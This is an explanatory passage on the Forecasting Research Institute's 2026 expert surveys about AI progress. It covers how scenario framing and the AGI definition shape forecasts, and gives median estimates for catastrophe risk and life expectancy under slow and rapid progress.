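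Asking for the best match avoids this problem but changes the meaning of the answer. The scenarios cover five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. Suppose each has a 40% chance of reaching the rapid level, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 1%, while the chance that at least three do is 32%. Two people who share this forecast should therefore give different answers if one counts three out of five as the best match (32%) and the other takes the description literally (1%).

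Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no option for stagnation. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that people who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some panelists thought it had already arrived. In the scenario's coding part, AI handles only about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, which no longer looks ambitious. But the label "slow" may have influenced people's idea of normal progress.

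The panel's forecast for AGI is also affected by a definition that combines several requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the 50% date to roughly 2057.

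In the next wave, from May and June 2026, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures, put the chance at 4% if progress is moderate, and thought slow, moderate and rapid progress 38%, 46% and 16% likely would put the overall chance at about 4.2%.

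In the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the scenarios to ask about benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The ten extra years could come from faster medical research, robots that care for the elderly or greater wealth. To find out how much of the gain depends on automated research, the institute would have to ask about two scenarios that differ only in how much research is automated.
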